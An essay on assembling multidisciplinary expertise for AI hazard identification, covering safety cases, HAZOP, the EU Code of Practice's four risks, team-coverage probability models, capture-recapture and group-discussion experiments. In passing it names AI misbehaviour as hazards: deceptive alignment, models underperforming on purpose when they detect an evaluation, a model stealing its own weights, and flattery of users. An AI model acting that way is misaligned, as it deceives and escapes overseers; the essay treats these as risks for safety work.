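# Assembling expertise for AI hazards that span biology, cybersecurity, machine learning and society

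## Why identifying AI hazards takes several kinds of expert

A general-purpose AI model can explain a laboratory method, search code for security flaws, work for hours as an autonomous agent and hold conversations with millions of people. All of these uses can cause harm, and the people who understand the harms work in different professions. Somebody still has to draw up a single list of what could go wrong, preferably before the model is released. Engineers in the chemical, nuclear and defence industries have drawn up such lists for decades, usually in meetings with a group of specialists. AI companies and government institutes have borrowed much of their vocabulary and some of their methods.

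### Hazards, safety cases and the claim to have found everything

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give high voltage and disease-causing agents as examples. In an AI model, the hazard may be a capability (finding exploitable software flaws), a behaviour (deceiving its overseers) or a condition of use (access to outside tools). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, distinguish a hazard from a hazardous event, which can cause harm, and from risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Hazard identification is the structured search for hazards before anyone estimates a probability.

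People can disagree about what belongs on the list of hazards. Feakins and colleagues give the example of goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a goal that is not quite the one they meant. This might count as a hazardous event only when it threatens billions of dollars in damage, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming, and it is unclear who decides. Some researchers count only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage, which leaves out, for instance, the psychological harm that a flattering model may do to its users.

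The list of hazards matters because people build safety cases on it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal ones in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The argument usually addresses each hazard in turn. In Feakins and colleagues' example, the top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe. The argument for it has a branch for each of two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Evidence about controls supports each branch.

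Even if the evidence is excellent and both branches hold, the top claim follows only if no other branch matters. The evidence would show that the listed hazards are under control, but safety requires that every hazard that could cause serious harm is under control. The argument therefore also needs a completeness claim, which is that hazard identification has missed nothing important. More testing of the listed hazards does nothing to establish this claim.

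Some regulators require such a claim. Regulation 16 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) requires those responsible for a British oil or gas installation to show in the safety case that they have identified every hazard that could cause a major accident. The next paragraph of the regulation limits this duty to what it is reasonable to expect of them when they submit the safety case. In practice, then, they must show that they searched diligently, since nobody can prove that a list of unknown length is complete.

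The UK Ministry of Defence treats hazard identification as the basis for all other safety work on a project. In *Hazard Identification and Analysis* (ASEMS Online, 2021), it warns that a team without enough operational and domain knowledge will probably miss important hazards or fill the log with unrealistic ones. These errors are hard to correct once engineers have fixed the design around them. At worst, the result is what the Ministry calls an "illusion of safety". This warning rests on practitioners' judgement rather than a measured miss rate, but a well-documented accident in the British armed forces is consistent with it.

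On September 2, 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, looks back on it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). A safety case from 2004–05 had declared the aircraft safe. The original manufacturers wrote it without the crews or engineers at the aircraft's home base, very few of whom knew it existed. The safety case had listed the fatal risk, but left it among the 40% without proper closure or mitigation. The accident is therefore better evidence of the need to ask people who know a system in service which listed hazards are urgent than of the need for them to find unlisted ones. Haddon-Cave also blames old design flaws, a history of leaks that alarmed nobody, and budget cuts, so the missing operators were one cause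 among several.

### The techniques that AI inherited from engineering

Engineers mostly search for hazards in groups. In a HAZID (hazard identification) session, typically held early in a project, a team holds a structured brainstorm about hazards, the events that might trigger them, their consequences and the controls already planned. Two other techniques give the discussion more structure.

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the British chemical company ICI. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, ICI wanted a formal method in the early 1960s because it had found that the quality of its safety reviews depended too much on who was in the team. The method spread through the chemical industry after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people. A HAZOP team starts from a full description of the system and its intended operation, then applies guidewords such as "no", "more"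 and "reverse" to each part.

The Ministry's worked example is a tanker refuelling a ship at sea, where fuel is meant to flow from one tank to the other. Considering "no flow", the team finds that a closed valve at the pump inlet would cut off the pump's supply, which may damage the pump and cause a leak and a fire, so it recommends an automatic cut-out. Considering "reverse flow", the team finds that fuel could siphon back when the crew disconnects the hose, so it recommends a non-return valve. The guidewords prompt these questions, but the team has to answer them. The first drawback the Ministry lists is that success depends on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge, which is much the same weakness that ICI had set out to fix. HAZOP also concentrates on single failures and can miss combinations of events.

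The structured what-if technique, SWIFT, is quicker and looser. Four to eight people take a whole system or subsystem and ask "what if?" questions by category, such as operating errors or loss of power. The leader withholds a checklist until the team runs out of ideas, so that they do not depend on it. ASEMS Online's *SWIFT* says the technique "relies exclusively on the knowledge of the participants", and that a later reviewer will struggle to detect an oversight because there is no formal structure to audit against.

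Because so much depends on who takes part, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a team analysing a hazardous chemical process to have expertise in engineering and operations, and to include an employee with experience of that specific process and someone who knows the method of analysis. *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, adds that the team may need people who understand alarms, maintenance, purchasing of parts and "how the work is actually performed", and that the team should document its assumptions for later reviewers.

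All of this assumes that the people in the room together know the whole system. That is reasonable for a fuel transfer, because a naval architect, a marine engineer and a captain can cover most of the system between them, have a drawing to refer to, and agree on what the equipment is for. There is no comparable drawing of a general-purpose AI model. Its developers do not specify most of its abilities in advance and often discover them by testing, so there is frequently no design intention to measure deviations against. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the complexity, breadth and non-linear interactions of these systems strain methods designed for bounded, predictable ones.

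Ready-made catalogues of AI risks reduce blind spots, but they don't remove the need for several kinds of expert. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning from Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett that such catalogues can give a misleading sense of completeness where empirical data are lacking. OSHA similarly advises that checklists in chemical plants work well for a stable process but may miss the most recent changes. This limitation matters for AI because models change every few months.

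### Four risks and the four fields behind them

European regulators have settled on a minimum list. The EU Code is the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only this chapter. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

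Under the Code, whose text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company compiles its own list of risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also assess four specified risks, whether or not they are on its list. For every risk it identifies, the company then writes scenarios, evaluates the model, estimates probability and severity, and sets criteria for what is acceptable. A risk that nobody lists goes through none of these steps. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and monitoring after release, which may catch a missed risk, but they too need someone able to recognise it.

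The drafters did not assign a profession to each of the four specified risks. Their definitions nevertheless line up roughly with four fields.

| Specified risk | Field that knows most about it | A part that needs another field |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN attacks or accidents | Biosecurity, alongside chemical and nuclear specialists | Whether a test drew out everything the model can do (machine learning) |
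| Cyber offence | Offensive cybersecurity | How people and institutions cope when critical systems fail (social science) |
| Loss of control | Machine learning and interpretability | Whether a model could copy itself out of secure storage (cybersecurity) |
| Harmful manipulation | Social science | How well a model can deceive or personalise its messages (machine learning) |

Biosecurity specialists know which laboratory steps are hard. That knowledge is needed to assess the Code's CBRN risk, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" at any stage from design and acquisition to release. A software engineer may be alarmed by a model that recites a textbook protocol, even if it adds little for a would-be attacker. Help with an experiment that keeps failing can matter much more, though it can look harmless. A human uplift study can measure how much a model helps by comparing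 what people achieve with and without it, but a biologist needs to choose a task about as difficult as the real one.

Finding a flaw is only one part of a cyberattack, though outsiders often equate the two. Intruders also have to reach the target, make the exploit work there, avoid detection and get something out of the attack. The Code's definition of cyber offence separates vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and the scaling of attacks, and people who have run real or simulated intrusions can judge which of these holds attackers back. They are also used to describing attackers concretely. One class in the Code's glossary covers groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target.

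Machine-learning specialists can judge whether a test measured what it was supposed to measure, which the other three fields all need to know. If a model scores badly on a set of virology questions, a virologist may be reassured, but a machine-learning researcher will ask whether the safety training made the model refuse, whether better prompts or tools would have raised the score, and whether the model recognised the test and underperformed. The Code's term for drawing out a model's full abilities is "model elicitation", and its definition of deception explicitly includes a model that detects an evaluation and does worse on purpose. A suspiciously good score may mean that the test questions were in the training data. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, can sometimes add evidence that its answers alone do not give. Loss of control is the risk closest to machine-learning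 specialists' own work, because it concerns a model's tendencies as well as its skills.

None of this shows how a model's output affects people. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, and it draws particular attention to long exchanges in which people do not notice the influence. A transcript shows what the model wrote, but psychologists, political scientists and others who study people and institutions are better placed to assess whether readers changed their minds, for how long, and whether a newspaper or an election authority would have corrected the falsehood. The Code includes some of their methods, such as interviews, surveys and community consultations. Social scientists are also the most likely to notice harm that involves no attacker, for example when an office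 stops checking a model's work because it has usually been right.

Fields of expertise correspond only loosely to risks. A biosecurity specialist is no authority on nuclear material. The Code's further examples, which range from public mental health to the concentration of power, require psychiatrists, lawyers and economists. Even within the four risks, some hazards belong to two fields at once. The Code counts AI models among possible insider threats and lists a model's theft of itself as one form of the threat, whereas security staff usually picture a spy or a disgruntled employee. Recognising that hazard requires combining knowledge of how data can leak from the network with knowledge of what the model might try. A boundary hazard is one that people can recognise only by combining knowledge from two or more fields.

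### One phrase with three meanings

Specialists who do meet may still misunderstand one another, because they use the same words for different things. The Code uses "risk modelling" to mean tracing the pathways by which a risk could turn into harm. Its glossary acknowledges that many people call this "threat modelling", but the Code avoids that term because it "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity". There it generally means working out who might attack a particular system, what they want and how they could get in.

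Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, use "threat model" in another way. Feakins and colleagues interpret this usage as similar to what safety engineers call a hazardous event. The phrase can therefore mean a study of attackers, a study of causal pathways, or the bad event itself.

Suppose a project leader asks three teams for their threat models. The security team may return a list of intruders and entry points, the biosecurity team a chain of steps from a question to an outbreak, and the alignment team a description of a model that schemes against its overseers. Each team has done what it was asked, and the leader may file the documents together as if they covered the same hazards. All three could omit the hazard of an office that has stopped checking its model's work, since that hazard involves no intruder, weapon or scheming.

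## Theory: why adding specialists does not add up to full coverage

In simple probability models, hiring more specialists should work well for filling gaps in a hazard list when one specialist can recognise the missing hazard alone. It should work much less well for boundary hazards, where different people each have part of the knowledge needed to recognise the hazard.

### Hazards that one specialist can recognise

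Suppose several analysts look for the same hazard, and each could recognise it without help. Analyst i finds it with probability pᵢ, and nobody's result affects anybody else's. The team misses the hazard only if every analyst misses it, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the analysts together. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this comes to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.75.

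*Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) used a version of this formula to reanalyse an old experiment with puzzles. In its Model A, a group succeeds whenever at least one member could have solved the puzzle alone. If each of k members has probability p of doing so, the group's probability of success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Discussion makes no difference in this model, and a larger group does better only because it is more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle.

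The same reasoning produces a curve of diminishing returns. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, studied how many faults in a user interface come to light as more people test or inspect it. Their formula is

Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ),

where N is the total number of problems, i the number of testers, and λ the chance that an average tester finds an average problem. The curve fitted data from eleven studies closely, but λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, with a mean of about 0.31. That spread makes a large difference to the share of problems a team should expect to find:

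| Testers | λ = 0.12 | λ = 0.31 | λ = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 31% | 58% |
| 3 | 32% | 67% | 93% |
| 5 | 47% | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 72% | 98% | over 99% |

At the mean value, the second tester adds 21 percentage points and the tenth adds about one. N only includes problems that this kind of tester has some chance of noticing, so a team whose tenth member finds almost nothing new may still have missed other kinds of problems. If ten biosecurity analysts have stopped finding new hazards, hiring an eleventh is probably a waste of money, but their results don't show whether a security specialist would find more.

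The formula also overstates coverage by treating all problems as equally hard to find. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out what happens when difficulty varies. Suppose an analyst misses easy hazards with probability 0.2 and hard ones with probability 0.8, and there are equal numbers of each. Two such analysts struggle with the same hazards. Both miss an easy hazard with probability 0.04 and a hard one with probability 0.64, so on average they both miss 34% of hazards. If their misses were independent, the average miss rate of 0.5 would imply only 25%. The difference, 0.09 as a probability, equals the variance of the miss probability across hazards. This variance is positive whenever hazards differ in difficulty, so assuming independence is too optimistic for a team that repeats one method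 on such hazards.

If one of the two is replaced by an analyst from another field, who finds the first analyst's hard hazards easy and vice versa, the pair misses each hazard with probability 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. This is lower than if their misses were independent. The same advantage arises whenever the two analysts' difficulties have a negative covariance, meaning that one tends to be less likely than usual to miss the hazards that the other is more likely to miss. This is the best formal argument for a mixed team, but it requires the analysts' difficulties to differ in practice. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin found signs that merely assigning software inspectors different perspectives may not raise coverage.

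The argument also holds only if each hazard is reasonably easy for at least one analyst to recognise. If neither analyst can recognise a hazard alone, each misses it with probability 1, and so does the pair.

### Eleven combinations and a laboratory

Biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine learning and social science can be combined into six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. No single field covers any of these 11 combinations. With n fields there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations, so adding a fifth field raises the number from 11 to 26. A company that counts chemistry and nuclear physics separately from biology has six fields and 57 combinations.

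Some of these combinations may contain no boundary hazard, and a hazard that seems to need four fields may turn out to be a chain of problems that pairs of specialists can handle. Still, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of specialists, and hiring someone for a new field does not by itself assign anyone to the fifteen new combinations.

For example, an AI agent might operate laboratory equipment through insecure software. A security specialist can recognise that an intruder could take control of the agent, and a biosecurity specialist can recognise that the equipment would be dangerous if misused. Either observation alone may not cause alarm, because weak software is common in laboratories, and so is equipment that is safe as long as authorised staff control it.

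If each specialist recognises their half of the hazard with probability 0.6, the chance that both halves are recognised is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Somebody must then put the halves together. If this happens with probability c, the team finds the hazard with probability 0.36c. The formula for a single field would give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84, which is only the chance that at least one specialist recognises their half.

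A dual specialist with the same skill in both fields holds both halves. If that person always connects them, the chance is the full 0.36.

| Who looks for the hazard | c = 0.2 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist from each field | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Two specialists from each field | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Ten specialists from each field | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| One dual specialist | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two dual specialists working separately | 0.59 | 0.59 |

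However large a team of single specialists is, its chance of success cannot exceed c. Twenty of them who hardly talk to one another do worse on this hazard than one dual specialist. At c = 0.2, doubling the staff from two to four roughly doubles the chance of success, while getting the original two to connect their findings more reliably, raising c to 0.8, quadruples it.

The model derives from Lorge and Solomon's Model B, in which a problem has several stages and a group succeeds if it has somebody able to complete each one. In one of their illustrations, 15% of people can solve both stages of a puzzle, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. Of every 100 groups of four, 61 would then succeed, including 13 in which no member could have solved the whole puzzle alone. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to match the old experiment's results, so the match shows that pooling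 could explain the groups' success but is a weak test of whether it does. Their model also assumes that members always pool their abilities, which amounts to setting c at 1. This assumption is more plausible for four students working on one puzzle than for two departments.

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and so are both values of c. The model's assumptions matter more:

- **The specialists recognise their halves independently.** A good system description might prompt both at once, and a bad one might mislead both. With individual probabilities of 0.6, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. At c = 0.8, the team's result would then lie between 0.16 and 0.48.
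- **Neither half is enough to prompt action.** If the security specialist has all weak software repaired as a matter of routine, the hazard may disappear without anyone having understood it. The danger is greatest when staff have a long list of repairs and rank this one low because they do not know what the software controls.
- **Recognition is over before the specialists meet.** In a good conversation, hearing one half may lead the other specialist to see what they had missed. If that works half the time, the 0.36 becomes 0.60, and at c = 0.8 the pair reaches 0.48 and beats the dual specialist.
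- **The dual specialist is as good as each single specialist.** This is a lot to ask of anyone. But at c = 0.2, a dual specialist needs a probability of only about 0.27 in each field to match the pair, against about 0.54 at c = 0.8.

On ordinary hazards, a dual specialist with 0.27 in each field would be a poor substitute for a single specialist with 0.6. The model therefore supports adding dual specialists to a team that communicates badly, but not replacing the single specialists with them. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) did find that "double experts" outperformed single specialists, but it studied usability problems, many of which one kind of expert could find alone.

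### Estimating what everyone missed

No one can count the hazards that every team missed, but we can compare what two teams found. Biologists use a similar comparison, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release a sample, then later catch another. If a third of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. According to *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*, Laplace derived the method's basic formula in 1786 to estimate the population of France.

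For two teams that find n₁ and n₂ hazards, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The second team has found m of the first team's n₁ hazards. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its n₂ hazards are the same share of the total, N, so m/n₁ = n₂/N. Suppose the teams find 20 and 15 hazards. If 10 hazards are on both lists, the formula gives a total of 30. The teams have listed 25 different hazards between them, so about five remain. If only 2 are on both lists, the formula gives a total of 150, of which the teams have listed 33 and missed 117.

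Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried the method on a British defence project in which two competing contractors kept separate hazard logs. Halfway through, excluding some optional features that the project later dropped, the logs contained 45 and 33 hazards with 22 in common, which implies a total of about 68. At the end they contained 40 and 41 with 35 in common, which implies a total of about 47, and the contractors had together listed 46 of these.

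Some of this apparently large improvement was probably real. However, matching hazards took judgement, and a different safety auditor did it each time. For example, one contractor had written "human error" where the other had separate entries for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. If the second auditor matched entries more generously, the overlap would have grown even if the search had not improved.

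The project also suited the method unusually well because both contractors had experienced safety engineers, used the same standard and statement of requirements, and spent almost the same number of hours on the early safety tasks. Specialists from different fields share much less, which causes several problems for the method.

The basic formula works only if every hazard is equally easy to find. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. One likely reason is that inspectors tend to find the same easy defects. Their lists then overlap heavily, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many defects remain.

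Experts from different fields can cause the opposite error. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, set out the arithmetic using an odds ratio, α:

α = (found by both × found by neither) / (found only by the first × found only by the second).

If the inspectors are independent, α is 1. Rearranging the equation gives the number of hazards that both missed, which in the example with 2 hazards in common is α × 18 × 13 / 2, or 117α. The estimate of 117 missed hazards is therefore right only if α is 1. For a security team and a biosecurity team, α will be well below 1, because the hazards that are easy for one team to find are hard for the other. If α is 0.1, both teams have missed about 12 hazards.

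In the extreme case, each team finds everything in its own field, two hazards belong to both fields, and there is nothing else to find. The true total is then 33, but the formula still gives 150. A small overlap may simply mean that the leader deliberately hired people who know different things.

Yet the estimate can also be too low, because boundary hazards that both teams are bound to miss appear in neither list. Homicide counts have the same problem. HRDAG (2015), a group that uses statistics to study human rights violations, points out that lists of homicides tend to include well-known victims killed in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses. Other killings are more often missing from every list. With specialists from two fields, then, one error raises the estimate and another lowers it, and nobody knows which is larger.

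More elaborate versions do not obviously solve this. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, the best choice for two inspectors was a version by the statistician Chapman that allows one inspector to be more capable than the other. But it assumes that this difference in ability is the same for all defects, which does not fit a virologist and a penetration tester, who differ in the kinds of problems they can find.

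The estimate also depends on recognising when two lists name the same hazard. With lists of 20 and 15 hazards and two matches, the estimate is 150. One more match lowers it to 100, and one fewer raises it to 300. *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches* (Seber, Huakau and Simmons, 2000) develops corrections for lists of diabetics in which wrong or mistyped details hide some of the matches. Two professions that use "threat model" for different things will also miss matches, and it would be hard to estimate how often.

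I would be inaccurate to call the method well tried even in software.

Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, concluded that researchers still needed experience of applying the method. Capture-recapture is most defensible within one field, for instance when two biosecurity teams search the same model separately. In that case it is most likely to err by underestimating the number of hazards, so a leader can treat the result as a rough minimum.

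Across fields, a record of where people have searched may be more useful than a number. Taylor says in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. For four fields, the record could start by listing the eleven combinations of two or more fields and who has examined each.

### Why a hazard can have no owner

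Finding a hazard does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Suppose the two specialists do work out that an intruder could misuse the laboratory's agent. The security team may see the danger as biological, while the biosecurity team sees the repair as a software job. Both have a point, so neither team fixes the software.

The French psychologist Jacques Leplat suggested in 1987 that accidents are most likely where two or more people, departments or machines control the same process. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built the idea into her theory of accidents, which treats safety as a problem of control. In a boundary area, two controllers manage neighbouring processes and nobody is sure who is in charge of the part between them, so neither may take a necessary action. In an overlap area, both controllers influence the same thing, and their decisions may conflict.

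Leplat gives the example of an iron and steel plant where accidents were frequent in the boundary area between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that showed transport workers the furnace's state stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. In his study of the steel industry, 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where activities overlapped, although these were a small percentage of all areas.

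The figure comes from one industry, and shared areas of a steelworks may be dangerous for other reasons, such as the heavy loads that pass through them. It is therefore better evidence that accidents cluster in shared areas than that divided responsibility causes them. The broken signal is more direct evidence for divided responsibility as a cause, but it is a single case.

Leveson cites Faverge's suggestion that such trouble grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. At an AI company where the security and biosecurity teams report through separate departments, that manager could be the chief executive, who is unlikely to hear about one insecure program in a laboratory.

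People may leave a task undone even when they know they share responsibility for it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. A person is less likely to act when others are present, because they assume that the others are responsible or have already acted. Much of the research concerns bystanders in staged emergencies, who have no assigned duties and will never meet again. Paid specialists have reputations to protect, so the effect may be weaker among them. Smaller groups, clear expectations and accountability reduce the effect.

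A serious objection is that overlap provides redundancy, since a second person can catch what the first one drops. If one owner follows up a hazard with probability 0.8, at least one of two equally diligent and independent owners should do so with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. On this view, a company should want its teams' duties to overlap.

Sociologists have long disagreed about redundancy. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and depend closely on one another, and that backups can add to the complication. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers, say that backups and overlapping duties help keep dangerous work safe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) discuss these two main schools in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and argue that the conclusions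 of high reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

Leveson objects that backups protect against parts that fail, while many accidents now happen even though nothing has failed. According to the trade magazine Control, she thinks industry must move beyond its traditional reliance on redundancy and treat safety as a control problem. In the laboratory example, the agent obeys its instructions and the equipment works, so a spare copy of either would not help.

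The detection formula shows how much diffusion of responsibility redundancy can offset. If a sole owner acts with probability 0.8, two owners do better only if each acts with probability above 0.55, and four only if each acts with probability above 0.33. Sharing a duty can therefore make each person considerably less diligent and still raise the chance that someone acts, provided that they act independently. But if everyone holds back for the same reason, such as a belief that another department is handling the matter, they all fail together and the extra owners add little.

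Redundancy should therefore outweigh diffusion of responsibility when each person can see the whole hazard, has a separate duty to check it and cannot rely on a colleague's check. Two biosecurity analysts who examine the same model and submit separate lists meet these conditions. The reverse should hold when people share one duty, the work is expensive and nobody can tell who has neglected it, as often happens with repairs. This favours having several people search for the same hazards but making one hazard owner responsible for the follow-up, with others free to check that the owner has acted.

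Teams have less backup for boundary hazards than an organisation chart might suggest. A second biosecurity specialist can stand in for the first, but a security specialist cannot. A team with one of each has two people working on the laboratory hazard, but no backup if either is absent.

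## Controlled experiments: what mixed groups and specialists find

A mixed team's success with boundary hazards depends heavily on c, the chance that its members put together what each has noticed. Psychologists have studied a closely related problem for four decades: whether people who each hold some of the facts manage to combine them by talking. Experiments on usability and on AI models add some evidence about what a specialist's knowledge contributes.

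### Facts that never reach the discussion

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked 228 psychology students, in groups of four, to choose a student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, each of the two rivals had four of each, and the rest of each profile was neutral. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, so A looked weak to each of them even though the group together held all eight good points. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can see the best choice only when they combine what they know.

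Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose candidate A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose facts were scattered among members. In the version that made candidate B look best, discussion strengthened the mistake, raising the share of students who preferred B from 61% to 75%. The researchers had warned everyone that other group members might have different information.

Dividing 18 by 83 gives about 0.22, close to the lower value of c in the earlier example. If anything, this ratio overstates how well the groups did, because all seven groups that chose A with scattered facts started with at least two members who already favoured it. There is little sign that anyone discovered A's merits through discussion.

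Probability partly explains this. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 0.3 chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, while a fact known to only one comes up with probability 0.3. By the same formula, extra searchers help when any of them could spot a hazard alone. In a discussion, though, it puts a lone specialist at a disadvantage, because the facts most likely to come up are those everyone already knows.

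Stasser and Titus argue that preferences make this worse, because people more easily remember facts that support the option they already prefer and feel that they ought to argue for it. In the groups with scattered facts, members remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, although most of them had read those points at the start.

People also get social rewards for repeating what others want to hear. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, describe an experiment in which people rated a partner as more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported their own preference. Such feedback led to even more discussion of those facts.

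Even a complete exchange of facts may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested people individually, giving them partial information about job candidates and then the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. They still hardly ever found the best candidate. They seem to have discounted evidence against the view they had already formed. A security specialist who has already judged a software flaw to be minor could do the same on learning what the software controls.

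Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis and found the same basic result. Groups whose facts were split among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group*. Larger groups talked for longer, but spent a greater share of the discussion on information every member already had.

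Nicholson and colleagues also report that, in the meta-analysis, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of the unique information a group brought out, but at only 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on unique information. This suggests that sharing each fact matters more than dwelling on it, though a correlation cannot rule out that better groups simply do both well.

Groups of language models have the same difficulty. According to *Consilience* (2026), Li, Naito and Shirado found it across 15 models, and neither a model's size nor its general reasoning strength reliably predicted success.

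### Instructions and roles that help

One of the easiest remedies is to have group members share facts before preferences. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups solved the hidden profile when they exchanged facts about the candidates before anyone stated a preference, compared with 7% when they began with preferences. Groups left to themselves tend to start with preferences. In 14 of the 17 discussions that Nicholson and colleagues analysed closely, the group began by asking each member whom they had picked.

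Other changes have had mixed results. The table draws on Nicholson and colleagues' review of earlier experiments.

| Change to the group or its task | Did members exchange more useful information? | Did decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|
| More members | No | No |
| Making the group answerable to an outside audience | No | No |
| Assigning each member one option to argue for | Yes | No |
| Ranking every option instead of picking one | Yes | Yes |
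| Making clear which member knows about what | Yes | Yes |

The last row is encouraging for teams of specialists, because people can already tell roughly who knows what from job titles. But knowing that a colleague is a virologist isn't enough for a security engineer to judge which of their own findings the virologist needs to hear.

Researchers disagree about whether a team benefits from starting out divided. Stasser and Titus expected it to help and designed some groups so that half of the members leaned towards B and half towards C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, against 24% of the groups that leaned towards B, a difference too small to mean much. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, found the opposite with 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one,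 whereas groups that disagreed beforehand did so more often. The later experiment tested disagreement more directly and with more groups, so it deserves more weight. In practice, this would mean collecting each specialist's judgement privately before a meeting and looking for differences.

In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict, which they warn could make the chosen solution harder to carry out. They also note that a devil's advocate may help less when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when a team would need the help most.

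Nicholson and colleagues tested an exercise based on the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and works out why. Groups of four students chose a university president, then imagined that the president's first year had gone badly and listed possible reasons. In the recordings, one student admitted pretending to see facts that were only on other people's sheets, and another had done the same.

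The results are weaker than they first appear. In the first study, the number of groups choosing the right candidate fell from 31 to 24 out of 56 after the exercise. Of the 25 groups that were initially wrong, 11 switched to the right candidate, but 18 of the 31 that were initially right switched away from it. Asking people what is wrong with their choice may simply make them abandon it, whether or not it is good.

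The second study added a control condition and 75 new groups. Among the groups that first chose wrongly, 10 of 33 corrected themselves after the exercise, compared with none of the 26 that did a word task instead. That is a real difference, but the analysis left out the 16 groups that chose correctly at first, which the exercise might have harmed. The control groups also had no comparable prompt to reconsider their decision, so the benefit may come from reconsidering rather than from imagining a failure.

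This flaw matters less for hazard identification than for hiring. A team that wrongly adds a hazard to its list can remove it after further checks, whereas a hiring committee that abandons the best candidate ends up with a worse one. The exercise is therefore better suited to adding hazards to a list than to deciding which to remove.

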